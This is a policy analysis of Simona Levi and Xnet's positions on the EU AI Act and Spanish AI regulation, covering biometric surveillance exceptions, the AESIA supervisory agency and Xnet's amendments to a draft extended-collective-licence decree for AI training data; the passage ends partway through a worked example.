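# Simona Levi on the EU AI Act and AI regulation in Spain

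## Simona Levi, Xnet and the European AI Act

Simona Levi is a theatre director, playwright and activist who has lived in Barcelona since 1990. In 2008 she co-founded Xnet, a digital-rights group that drafts legal texts and lobbies for them in Barcelona, Madrid and Brussels. Her view of AI rules matters partly because Spanish governments ask for it. According to Xnet's *Simona Levi (Founder)* (2015), a profile it still updates, she sits on a working group on European digital sovereignty at Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and has advised bodies including the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. Because the profile comes from her own group, its praise of her is less reliable than its list of her posts.

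Xnet began by working on copyright, under the name eXgae, and its habit of presenting written proposals dates from then. In 2010 Levi appeared before the Spanish parliament's subcommittee on intellectual property with a charter drafted by participants in the Free Culture Forum, Xnet's annual conference. Its proposals included abolishing the levy on private copying and reforming the societies that collect royalties for authors. Xnet has since lobbied on net neutrality, open-source software in public institutions and the protection of whistleblowers. It has also gone to court, and credits 15MpaRato, a campaign it launched in 2012 over the bailed-out bank Bankia, with the conviction of 65 politicians and bankers. On its website, Xnet describes itself as an activist project without offices or salaries, which pays for particular tasks when it finds funding. A group run this way cannot answer every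 consultation, so its silence on an article of an AI law is weak evidence of its position.

Since 2018 Levi has designed and co-directed a postgraduate course called Technopolitics and Rights in the Digital Era, first at Pompeu Fabra University and then at the University of Barcelona. "Technopolitics" is Xnet's word for using networks to organise political action by citizens. In 2019 she and a group of families began a plan to replace large technology companies' software in schools, and 11 Barcelona schools have used the resulting tool since 2021. The project led to a report on digital policy that she wrote in 2021 at the request of the European Parliament's president. The school project is the part of her earlier work closest to AI regulation, because it concerns who controls the software that a public institution makes people use.

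European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2018) announced on 2 May 2018 that Xnet had joined its network, which has more than 50 non-governmental organisations according to EDRi's *Our Network*. EDRi's notice *Member leaving* reports that Xnet withdrew after five years as a full voting member because of a long disagreement with EDRi's board over governance. The board had temporarily suspended Xnet in December 2021. The notice is undated, but five years from May 2018 would be spring 2023, and the Internet Archive saved a copy on 28 April of that year.

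Xnet had already left EDRi by 3 May 2023, when EDRi (2023) was urging members of the European Parliament to protect people's rights in their upcoming vote on the AI Act. EDRi's positions from then on can be attributed to Xnet only where Xnet signed them. Xnet could still do so because the two organisations had agreed that they could work together on campaigns.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in Spain, although Spain must set penalties and name the authorities that enforce it. The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers by the harm they can do (European Parliament, 2024).

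The top category consists of practices that nobody may sell or use. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, its examples included a toy with a voice assistant that encourages children to do dangerous things (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*) and "social scoring" by governments. The final list also covers some biometric surveillance, with exceptions.

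Software that ranks job applicants belongs to the high-risk tier. A company may sell it only after putting in place risk management, controls on the quality of the training data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The tier covers AI for a list of sensitive uses, such as employment, education and policing. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device or lift, or is itself such a product, where that law requires an outside check. A provider that thinks its system poses no significant risk, despite falling within a listed use, can treat it as lower-risk if it documents that assessment and registers the system in an EU database.

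The Act imposes far fewer duties on the two lower tiers. A chatbot on a shop's website is limited risk, so customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter is minimal risk and brings no further duties.

The Act places most duties on "providers" and fewer on "deployers". *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, defines these as developers and users. If a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there. The applicant has no duties and few rights, mainly to complain to an authority and, for some decisions with serious effects, to ask the deployer for an explanation.

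General-purpose AI models fit badly into these tiers, because the same model can suggest a recipe and rank applicants. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an expert report for Italy's communications regulator (Renda, de Minico and Imperiali, 2026), the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced lawmakers to reopen negotiations and add separate rules. Providers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

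The European Commission and the member states share enforcement of the AI Act. National market surveillance authorities, including Spain's AESIA, supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The final text of the "digital omnibus on AI", an amending law of July 2026, also gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Among systems built on a company's own model, national authorities still supervise those in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

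Spanish authorities also remain responsible for supervising most deployers, such as town halls that use AI. If a school in Catalonia uses a chatbot that an American company built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the company and Spanish authorities supervise the school. A Spanish authority that suspects the company of a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will act. So the AI Office in Brussels will often handle a Spanish group's complaint about one of the largest AI companies.

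### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The high-risk duties for listed uses should have begun on 2 August 2026. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier, and postponed them by 16 months. It postponed the duties for AI in products by a year. As of December 2026, the dates are these:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties |
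| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots; the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |

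The powers that took effect in August 2026 let the Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The transparency duties took effect on the same day. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's guide, points this out to companies that might think the whole Act is on hold. Providers whose image, sound, video or text generators were already on the market had until 2 December to mark the output as artificial.

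The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, as were the national authorities. The Council, which represents the member states, also presented the change as a step towards a more competitive Europe, in a statement that the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, republished as *Artificial Intelligence*. The Parliament had approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Renda and colleagues, by contrast, write of a "crisis phase" of the AI Act and count both the omnibus proposal and the US administration's stance as pressure towards deregulation.

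The exemption for systems already on the market may matter as much as the new dates. A high-risk system placed on the market before its deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes its design, and one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A Spanish public body could therefore run an unchanged high-risk system for more than three years from now before those duties apply, though data-protection law and the Act's bans apply in the meantime.

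### Rights-based and industry-friendly regulation

People debating the Act often call proposals "rights-based" or "industry-friendly". These labels are useful only if they refer to something in a legal text. A rights-based change gives people affected by AI more protections that they, or a public body acting for them, can enforce. It might add a ban, delete an exception, require deployers to assess harm before they use a system, or let people complain and demand reasons. An industry-friendly change lowers the cost or legal risk of selling and using AI. It might narrow the definition of high risk, delay a deadline, reduce paperwork, accept compliance with one law as compliance with another, or cap fines.

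The omnibus's two new bans are rights-based, but much of the rest is industry-friendly, including the postponement. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures to support that understanding. "Small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, may file simplified documentation, and their maximum fines are lower.

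Some provisions are hard to classify. For instance, bodies that protect fundamental rights may demand documents about an AI system, but under the omnibus they must request them from the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. This adds an intermediary, but the authority must also obtain the documents from the company where necessary, and the bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

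Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, gives a fuller list of industry-friendly complaints in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He faults the Act for defining AI too broadly, for burdening companies twice where it overlaps with other laws, and for weighing risks without weighing benefits. The paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, which is a reason to read it as evidence of what part of the industry wants changed, though that support does not make its legal points wrong.

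Both labels describe the direction of a change, not its merits. The European Parliament and Council say their simplifications preserve the level of protection, and anyone who disagrees has to show which protection people lose.

"Industry-friendly" rules also do not necessarily favour large companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a federation of small technology firms, welcomed the Commission's proposal but asked for more emphasis on innovation. It supported the "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out new systems under an authority's supervision. Simplified documents for small firms make the law cheaper for them but do not help Google. So the recurring question in Levi's work, whether AI rules serve citizens or large companies, is separate from whether the rules are strict or lenient.

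### What the evidence can show

The record of Levi's and Xnet's positions consists of joint letters, amendments and essays or interviews, and they do not prove the same things.

Xnet's signature on a joint letter shows that it was willing to support the letter's demands in public, but not that it wrote them or would have prioritised them. The signature is even weaker evidence of Levi's own views, unless she signed in her own name.

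An amendment shows what Xnet wanted enacted more precisely than a campaign slogan does, because someone had to choose the article and the exact words. But people draft amendments to a particular text, so they tend to omit issues that text doesn't cover, and they may ask for what they think they can get rather than what they ideally want.

Levi's essays and interviews are the best evidence of what she thinks, at least at the time. In them she can reject the premises of a law, which is hard to do in an amendment. But her opinions in an essay do not commit Xnet, and her criticism of an article of the AI Act in an interview does not prove that she or Xnet asked a legislator to change it.

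## Biometric surveillance and security exemptions: campaigns and joint statements

Xnet has stated its position on face recognition in public places mostly by signing statements that other organisations drafted. In 2021 and 2023 it signed calls for the EU to ban remote biometric identification in such places without exceptions, a much broader ban than the one in the AI Act. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

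### The ban in Article 5 and its exceptions

Article 5 forbids "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. "Real-time" means that the system compares faces as the camera captures them, or after a negligible delay. A publicly accessible space can be private property, such as a stadium or shopping centre. But the ban covers only law enforcement, so a shopkeeper who scans customers' faces is subject to other rules, mainly data-protection law.

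The police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of one of 16 kinds of crime, among them murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

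Even for such a purpose, the member state must first pass a law that permits the use, and it may permit fewer uses than the Act does, or none. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. In an urgent case, the police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They also cannot make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on a match alone.

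The rule for searching recorded footage is looser because the Act treats this as a high-risk use rather than banning it. Police searching for a suspect need authorisation, but they can request it up to 48 hours after they begin, and the crime need not be one of the 16. They don't need authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Even these conditions, like the other duties for listed high-risk uses, won't apply until December 2027.

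Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them.

### Face recognition at a demonstration

Suppose the police in Barcelona expect property damage at a demonstration and want to compare every face in the square, live, with a database of known activists. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids this, because finding out who attended is not a permitted purpose and property damage is not a threat to anyone's life.

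Suppose the police have evidence that a man wanted for murder will be in a certain square one afternoon. They could ask for authorisation to look for him if Spanish law allows it. The AI bill that Spain's government presented in May 2026 would permit live identification in public only in critical cases and with a court order, according to a summary by La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office. A judge could then approve the use of cameras around the square that afternoon to find him. The cameras would still scan everyone else's face, which is the basic reason campaigners object to any exception.

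If the police only film the march and the footage shows someone breaking a window, they can run that person's face through a database afterwards. Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian group writing in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), warns that they could also identify protesters they don't suspect of any crime. The warning goes further than the Act's text, which forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence or a missing person. But a "foreseeable threat" of an offence counts as a link, and police could claim there was such a threat at many demonstrations.

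If the government says that the demonstration threatens national security, and the surveillance is covered by Article 2(3), then the ban and the requirements for authorisation, registration and assessment no longer apply. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists from several countries, concluded that the police could then freely use AI surveillance on climate protests.

*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) gives reasons to think it is harder than that. The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so a system that the police also use against ordinary crime stays under the Act. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security in terms of activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism, and has distinguished these from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones. By that definition,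 broken windows are a matter of public security, which the Act covers. The Court also held in 2020 that the national-security exception in EU law extends only to purely governmental activity. If the police relied on data that a private company had collected, data-protection law would still apply. Article 2(3) of the Act makes no such distinction, and Vogiatzoglou thinks it arguably conflicts with this ruling.

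So it would be hard to justify the exemption for an ordinary demonstration. The bigger problem is finding out that it has been used. The AI Act would then require neither a judge's approval nor an entry in a register, so demonstrators might never learn that they had something to challenge.

### The statements that Xnet signed

On 30 November 2021 Xnet signed *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, which EDRi and nine other organisations had drafted in response to the Commission's proposal. The signatories wanted the ban to cover every user, not only the police, and recorded footage as well as live video. They also wanted all the exceptions removed, arguing that these undermined the EU Charter's requirements of necessity and proportionality. A note at the end calls the text a "baseline agreement" and says that some signatories hold more extensive positions, so Xnet's signature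 shows only the minimum it wanted.

The second statement, *EU Trilogues* (2023), dates from July 2023, when the Parliament, Council and Commission were beginning to negotiate the final text. EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty International and ten other groups drafted it, and Xnet is the last of the 150 names on it. The signatories repeated the demand for a full ban "by all actors, without exception". They also asked negotiators to reject the Council's "blanket exemption" for national security, which the 2021 statement had not mentioned. The 2023 statement is better evidence of Xnet's own position, because Xnet had left EDRi by then and was not signing out of loyalty as a member.

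The final law met some of the demands in these statements, but few of those about surveillance:

| Demand | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Ban live identification in public places without exception | Banned for law enforcement, with three groups of exceptions |
| Apply the ban to private companies | Not banned; high-risk duties and data-protection law apply |
| Ban identification from recorded footage | Allowed as a high-risk use |
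| Ban AI that predicts crime | Banned only where a prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| No blanket exemption for national security (2023 only) | Exemption adopted |
| A right to complain to a national authority (2023 only) | Adopted |

Xnet is also listed as a partner of Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance, but is not one of the 14 organisations that lead it. The campaign defines such surveillance as processing people's biometric data in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted way. Reclaim Your Face's *The problem* argues that scanning everyone in a public place treats them all as suspects, and that people who know they are being watched censor themselves. In May 2022, the campaign's petition, a formal European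 Citizens' Initiative, had just over 70,000 of the one million signatures needed to oblige the Commission to respond.

Xnet did not sign two of the coalition's other letters: *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), which 52 organisations addressed to the EU's justice commissioner, and *Open letter to MEPs* (2022). Little can be inferred from this, because EDRi, to which Xnet then belonged, signed both, and Reclaim Your Face signed the second as a campaign.

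Xnet published an open letter asking the Spanish government for a commission of enquiry into whether the country needed a moratorium on face recognition. This is probably the letter from Spanish academics that Biometric Update reported in April 2021 in *European privacy advocates urge biometric surveillance prohibition*. The letter's demand was much milder than a permanent ban, but it covered the sale of the technology as well as its use, and private as well as public companies.

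There is no known statement by Levi herself on Article 5, though an interview, particularly in Catalan or Italian, could contain one. None of the titles in Xnet's list of its policy texts is about Article 5.

### Xnet on other kinds of surveillance

Xnet explained its reasoning about surveillance most fully in 2020, when writing about the pandemic. *About the debate on Covid19 apps* rejects the tracking then in use in China, Singapore and South Korea, and says that publishing maps of infected people seriously violated their privacy. It also disagrees with people who thought the data could hardly be used without harming rights. Phone companies already keep records of where customers have been, and customers can request their own. Xnet proposed automating this, so that infected people could choose to reconstruct their movements over the previous 15 days and go through them with a doctor. It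 considered the handling of such records a serious intrusion when done by third parties, but not when done by the person they belonged to.

The text contains two further tests. The first is whether collecting data leads to any action. If an app only tells a sick person which number to call, an online questionnaire would do the same without storing anything. The second applies to data about whole populations. Xnet was happy for this data to be used if it was strongly anonymised, open to citizens as well as governments and companies, and processed by published methods.

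The test of usefulness applies easily to face recognition, since one can ask what any camera achieves that a less intrusive method would not. Live face recognition fails the tests of consent and anonymity by design, because people crossing a square cannot opt in and the system's purpose is to identify them. The 2020 principles therefore support the ban that Xnet backed a year later, but don't fully justify it. In the same text, Xnet noted that phone records exist to help solve police cases, and called it fortunate that the law allowed their use without consent only for that purpose. Searching recorded footage for one suspect is fairly similar, yet the 2021 and 2023 statements would ban it.

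Xnet has also campaigned against "Chat Control", its opponents' name for a regulation on child sexual abuse that the Commission proposed in 2022. As proposed, it would let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan messages for abuse material. In its campaign title, Xnet calls it a law for the automated monitoring of European citizens' intimate conversations. Xnet's *Who we are* lists the group as a member of Stop Scanning Me, a coalition against the proposal. The campaign seems to have begun before the European elections of June 2024.

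The objection to checking everyone to find a few offenders applies equally to a camera that scans a crowd. The objection about intimacy is weaker there, because people in a street expect to be seen, though not to be identified by name. The objection about encryption doesn't apply. Someone could consistently oppose Chat Control and accept Article 5's exceptions, so the campaign adds to the evidence about Xnet in the joint statements but could not replace it.

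"Pegasus for everyone", another title among Xnet's posts on civil liberties, refers to spyware that governments have used to take over people's phones. Pegasus is more relevant to the national security exemption in Article 2(3) than to Article 5. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal as a bad precedent because governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight. The argument, which is Vogiatzoglou's and not Xnet's, applies directly to face recognition under the same exemption. However, spyware attacks a chosen person's phone, while a live camera scans everyone who passes.

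### The governments' case and the lobbying behind it

The governments' legal argument is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Danes je nov dan replies that the treaties don't require a complete exclusion, and that states must still act proportionately when they use AI. The practical argument is that a ban without exceptions would hinder the police in rare emergencies. If someone had abducted a child and the police had a photograph, they could not search a station's cameras live. The joint statements do not discuss that case in any detail. Their signatories' position has to be that a better chance of finding the child does not justify a system that can identify everyone in the station, which many people who dislike surveillance would hesitate to say.

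Critics also doubt that the exceptions will remain rare. In *Open letter to MEPs*, Reclaim Your Face argued that the Commission's draft in practice gave a legal basis to uses that data-protection law should already prohibit. The final Act does not itself give the police that basis, since each country has to pass its own law, but it does list acceptable purposes that governments can copy.

Investigate Europe examined more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other countries, including Italy and Sweden, supported this position at a later meeting. A year later France, Italy and five others tried to add to the list of crimes for which police could use live face recognition. France also wanted to keep the ability to search for people by a badge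 or accessory showing their religion or politics, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. It warned that companies might otherwise move to places with less regard for fundamental rights.

Spain also took a side while it chaired the Council during the final negotiations. In October 2023, its ambassador called predictive policing an important tool for law enforcement, three months after Xnet had signed a demand to ban it.

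Police forces lobbied too. According to an internal document quoted in Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, an informal group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board was responsible for "important changes" to the Council's position, including on remote biometrics. Lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence, but the ambassadors' minutes leave little doubt that governments sought these exemptions.

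Experts disagree about how much the exemptions matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer and critic of governments' use of algorithms, told Investigate Europe that they would have little effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answered that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Both can be right, but van Brakel's point matters more for demonstrations, because a court ruling two years later does not help someone who stayed at home to avoid surveillance.

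### The Commission and Italy, July 2026

An Italian draft decree would have let police use face recognition in public places. *IA e riconoscimento facciale, slitta il voto Ue* (Gilardi, 2026) describes the permitted circumstances as extensive. Asked about the draft on 30 July 2026, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that face recognition in publicly accessible spaces "is a prohibited practice", but added that he did not have all the details and would not prejudge the Italian debate, according to Sarda News' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026). Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported that government sources said Italy would continue to respect the AI Act. The same day, after objections from the opposition, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote.

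Regnier's first sentence was too broad, because a country may legislate for the uses that Article 5 permits. Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, listed those uses the next day: missing people and victims, an imminent terrorist threat, and a short list of serious crimes. A decree would comply with the Act if it kept to the Act's purposes and safeguards, which rule out letting police scan a square for general public safety.

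On 1 October, McConvey reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) that Italy had begun using live facial recognition, while the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance. Four years earlier, Reclaim Your Face had praised Italy for Europe's first moratorium on facial recognition in public.

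## AESIA and Spanish AI rules: the amendments Xnet drafted

The most detailed text Xnet has written about AI law concerns copyright. It rewrites a Spanish draft decree of November 2024 that would have let an AI developer buy a single licence covering huge numbers of books, songs or pictures. The evidence on AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is limited to one open letter from 2022, which other groups drafted.

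### AESIA and the ministry above it

Spain set up AESIA about ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act, approving the agency's statute in Royal Decree 729/2023 of 22 August 2023. The agency is based in A Coruña, Galicia. Its tasks include inspecting AI systems, penalising breaches, advising companies and public bodies, and running supervised environments where developers can test new systems.

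Under Spanish law AESIA is a "state agency", which has its own budget and staff but belongs to a ministry, in this case the Ministry for Digital Transformation. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a political appointee, presides over the agency and chairs its governing council. The government has less control over the data protection agency, the AEPD, which is by law an independent authority. A committee of the Congress of Deputies has to ratify the government's choice of AEPD president.

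The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not forbid placing them under a ministry. The objection to Spain's arrangement is that the secretary of state who presides over AESIA is also responsible for the national AI strategy, which depends partly on companies and public bodies adopting AI. If AESIA found a serious fault in a system that the ministry had funded, its president would have to publicise a failure of their own department. Defenders can answer that an agency close to a ministry gets money and attention more easily, and that courts can review its decisions. The objection seems stronger for AI that public bodies use than for private companies' products, because the ministry has less at stake in those products.

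AESIA shares the supervision of AI with other bodies. The government's first draft of an AI governance bill, which the cabinet approved on 11 March 2025, gave biometric systems and border management to the AEPD, courts to the General Council of the Judiciary, and elections to the Central Electoral Board. Financial regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, such as software that decides who gets a loan, and AESIA would supervise the rest. Under that draft, a complaint about police face recognition at a demonstration would go to the AEPD, and a complaint about software that ranks job applicants would go to AESIA.

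The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small firms. The 2025 draft added a minimum of €7.5 million or 2% for banned practices. Spain has to write the penalties into its own law, so AESIA's power to fine depends on parliament passing the bill. The government presented it in May 2026, nine months after the Act's rules on penalties began to apply.

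### The 2022 letter about AESIA

In September 2022, when AESIA was still a proposal, Xnet signed an open letter that Fair Trials published as *Civil society organizations claim our role to the Spanish Agency* (2022). Seven groups drafted it, including Civio, which investigates public institutions, and Algorace, which works on racism and algorithms. Statewatch's *Spain*, a notice about the letter, reports 60 signatories. They included archivists, a consumers' confederation, Catalan parents' associations and Barcelona taxi drivers.

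The signatories welcomed the agency and asked to help design it. They wanted it to be "an independent body, transparent in its entire structure", to make algorithms understandable to the public, to check that automated processes are fair, and to hold both public and private bodies accountable for discrimination. The letter does not define independence. It's hard to see how an agency whose president is a secretary of state meets that demand, though the signatories may have meant something weaker, such as freedom from instructions in individual cases.

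The demand for participation partly succeeded. In meetings in September 2022 and May 2023, the secretary of state's office promised IA Ciudadana, a coalition of civil-society groups, to develop an observatory of the social impact of algorithms. The observatory would operate under AESIA, and civil society would formally take part in it. Campaigners later had to ask the government to create it.

The letter is only a page long, so Xnet is very unlikely to have missed the call for independence when it signed. Levi herself has made no known statement about AESIA, and none of the titles in Xnet's *Recommendation of policies* mentions the agency or the AI bill.

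### The Digital Rights Charter

Xnet had an official role in an earlier Spanish text on AI, the charter of digital rights. In June 2020, the secretary of state's office convened a group of experts to help write it, and the Spanish government's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021) names Levi, Xnet's co-founder, as one of them. In November 2020, the government put a draft out for public consultation, and Xnet then submitted amendments. Xnet's *Amendments Spanish Digital Rights Charter* announces them in a sentence without describing any of the changes, so there is no basis for saying what Xnet wanted the Charter to say about algorithms, or which of its requests succeeded.

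The AI section of the final Charter of July 2021 recognises a right not to suffer discrimination through AI-based decisions, and calls for transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability and human oversight. It also lets people ask for a human to intervene and challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially. Several of these ideas reappear in the 2022 letter on AESIA, but they were common in European debates by then, so the resemblance doesn't show that Xnet contributed them.

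The text Xnet wrote for a different charter, the Catalan government's, gives a better idea of its general approach. In it, Xnet warned against "segregating" digital rights from other rights and argued that the digital space should not be a "state of exception". The consultation draft of the Spanish government's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020) took a similar approach in its first article, under which people have the same rights online and offline, subject to limits that the law may set for each. On that view, a person who loses a job because of an algorithm mainly needs the existing rules on dismissal and discrimination to work, and only sometimes needs a new right.

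The Charter is not legally binding. España Digital's *Protection of Digital Rights*, a government page, describes it as lacking a "normative nature" and presents it as a guide to interpreting and applying the law. A rejected job applicant could cite it in an argument but could not sue an employer for breaching it.

### How the copyright licence would have worked

The draft decree on licences, which would have had legal force, concerned the material that developers copy to train general-purpose AI models. EU copyright law has an exception for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under the Spanish version, Article 67 of Royal Decree-law 24/2021, a developer may copy works it can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Owners who have done so can refuse permission or charge for it, but the rest receive no payment.

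Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL for AI* (2024) explains that the government feared a "foreseeable" mass opt-out by rights owners would obstruct the development of AI in Spain, but assumed that many of them would agree if they were paid. Its solution was the extended collective licence, which Scandinavian countries had long used for other purposes. A collecting society, such as one that manages writers' rights, sells a licence for its members' works. The law then extends the licence to works of the same kind by non-members, unless they object.

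The government presented the draft on 19 November 2024, according to Bustamante (2025), in *Draft royal decree regulating the granting of extended collective licences*. Under the text of the draft, the Spanish government's *Proyecto de Real Decreto*, a licence would have gone through these steps:

1. A collecting society that wants to sell a licence applies to the Ministry of Culture for a certificate that it is sufficiently representative. It has to explain why separate deals with every owner would be impracticable, and how it will share out the income.
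2. The ministry considers the size of the society's repertoire, the number of its members and whether other societies manage the same rights.
3. The society announces the planned licence in the official state gazette, naming the developer, at least ten working days before granting it. It does not have to contact owners individually.
4. The licence runs for up to three years. Any owner who has not authorised it may object at any time, and it stops applying to that owner's works within ten working days.
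5. The developer then has ten working days from the society's notice to exclude those works. It must also explain on its website how to object.

An author who had already reserved her rights against data mining would thus have had to notice an announcement in the gazette and refuse a second time. The draft would also have included a non-member's works by default, but paid her a share of the income only if she told the society she wanted one.

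### What Xnet wanted to change

Xnet accepted the idea of the licence and rewrote its terms. It gave three aims: to cut paperwork that might slow innovation, to remove ambiguities that create legal uncertainty, and to set fair tariffs that would not hold back non-profit or open-source development or encourage monopolies. These are the main changes:

| Article | Government's draft | Xnet's version |
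|---|---|---|
| 1.1(d) and 5 | Owners can object "at any time" | Owners object within a set period, 30 days after the communication |
| 1.1(f), new | No condition about prices | Tariffs must follow "criteria of proportionality" |
| 2.4 | No licence for rights that the law already obliges owners to manage collectively | Deleted |
| 3.1, new | A society applies for a certificate if it is interested | A society that a developer approaches "has the obligation to manage the licence requested", within 30 days |
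| 3.2(g) and 3.3(h), new | The ministry looks only at how representative the society is | It also looks at tariffs and at fairness in sharing out income |
| 4 | Non-members share the income if they ask to | Non-members share it unless they refuse |
| 6.1 | At least 10 working days' notice in the gazette | 30 working days |

The change to Article 4 is the best of these for authors. In a margin note, Xnet calls this reversal of the burden "very important" and argues that acceptance should be the default, "but INFORMED". A novelist whose work helps train a model would then be entitled to a share without claiming it. Xnet does not specify in its text how the society would find her to pay her.

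Xnet's version also treated authors' silence as consent, but it was worse for them because it gave them only 30 days to object. The government's draft let them object at any time, and with good reason. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which the decree was meant to apply, lets owners who have not authorised the society exclude their works "at any time", so a 30-day limit would probably have been unlawful. Xnet explains in another note that "retroactivity" would create too much legal uncertainty for AI development. The worry is reasonable, because removing a book's influence from a trained model can mean training it again.

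The limit also conflicts with Xnet's insistence on informed consent. Xnet wanted societies to inform owners and tripled the notice period, but it kept the sentence in Article 6 that makes a notice in the official gazette sufficient. Few illustrators read the gazette, and one who missed the notice would lose the chance to object, possibly for as long as three years.

The tariff clause is the part most specific to Xnet. The new Article 1.1(f) would require prices that allow access for developers working "without profit or on open-source technology". Spanish law already obliged collecting societies to give reductions to non-profit cultural bodies, so a discount for non-profit AI developers was a modest extension. Xnet did not propose a figure or ask for free licences. Its two additions to Article 3 mention only non-profit developers, so a company that sells services based on an open-source model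 would benefit under Article 1, but the ministry would not have to consider such companies when deciding on the certificate. Xnet also does not define open source, so a very large company that publishes its models might have claimed the discount too.

It is odd to make the ministry examine prices when it certifies a society's representativeness, since a society can represent nearly every songwriter in Spain and still charge too much. Xnet argues in its note on Article 3 that without this check, the licences could produce bias and de facto monopolies. It has a point, because if only the richest developers can afford a society's catalogue, a nominally open licence is in practice exclusive to them. A separate rule on prices would have dealt with this more clearly.

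### An example: a non-profit with an open model

Suppose a foundation in Valencia wants to train a language model on recent Spanish novels and publish the model for anyone to use. Many publishers have reserved their rights, so the data-mining exception does not cover their books. (If the foundation qualified as a research organisation and was doing scientific research, a separate exception would allow the copying, and authors could not opt out of it.) The foundation asks the writers' collecting society for an extended licence.

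Under the government's draft, the society might reply that it has no plans to offer one, since the decree doesn't oblige it to apply for the certificate. Spain's intellectual property law does oblige societies to negotiate over the rights they manage, but that would not give the foundation the works of non-members. If the society does apply and charges every developer €300,000, a large technology company could easily pay, but the foundation might not be able to.

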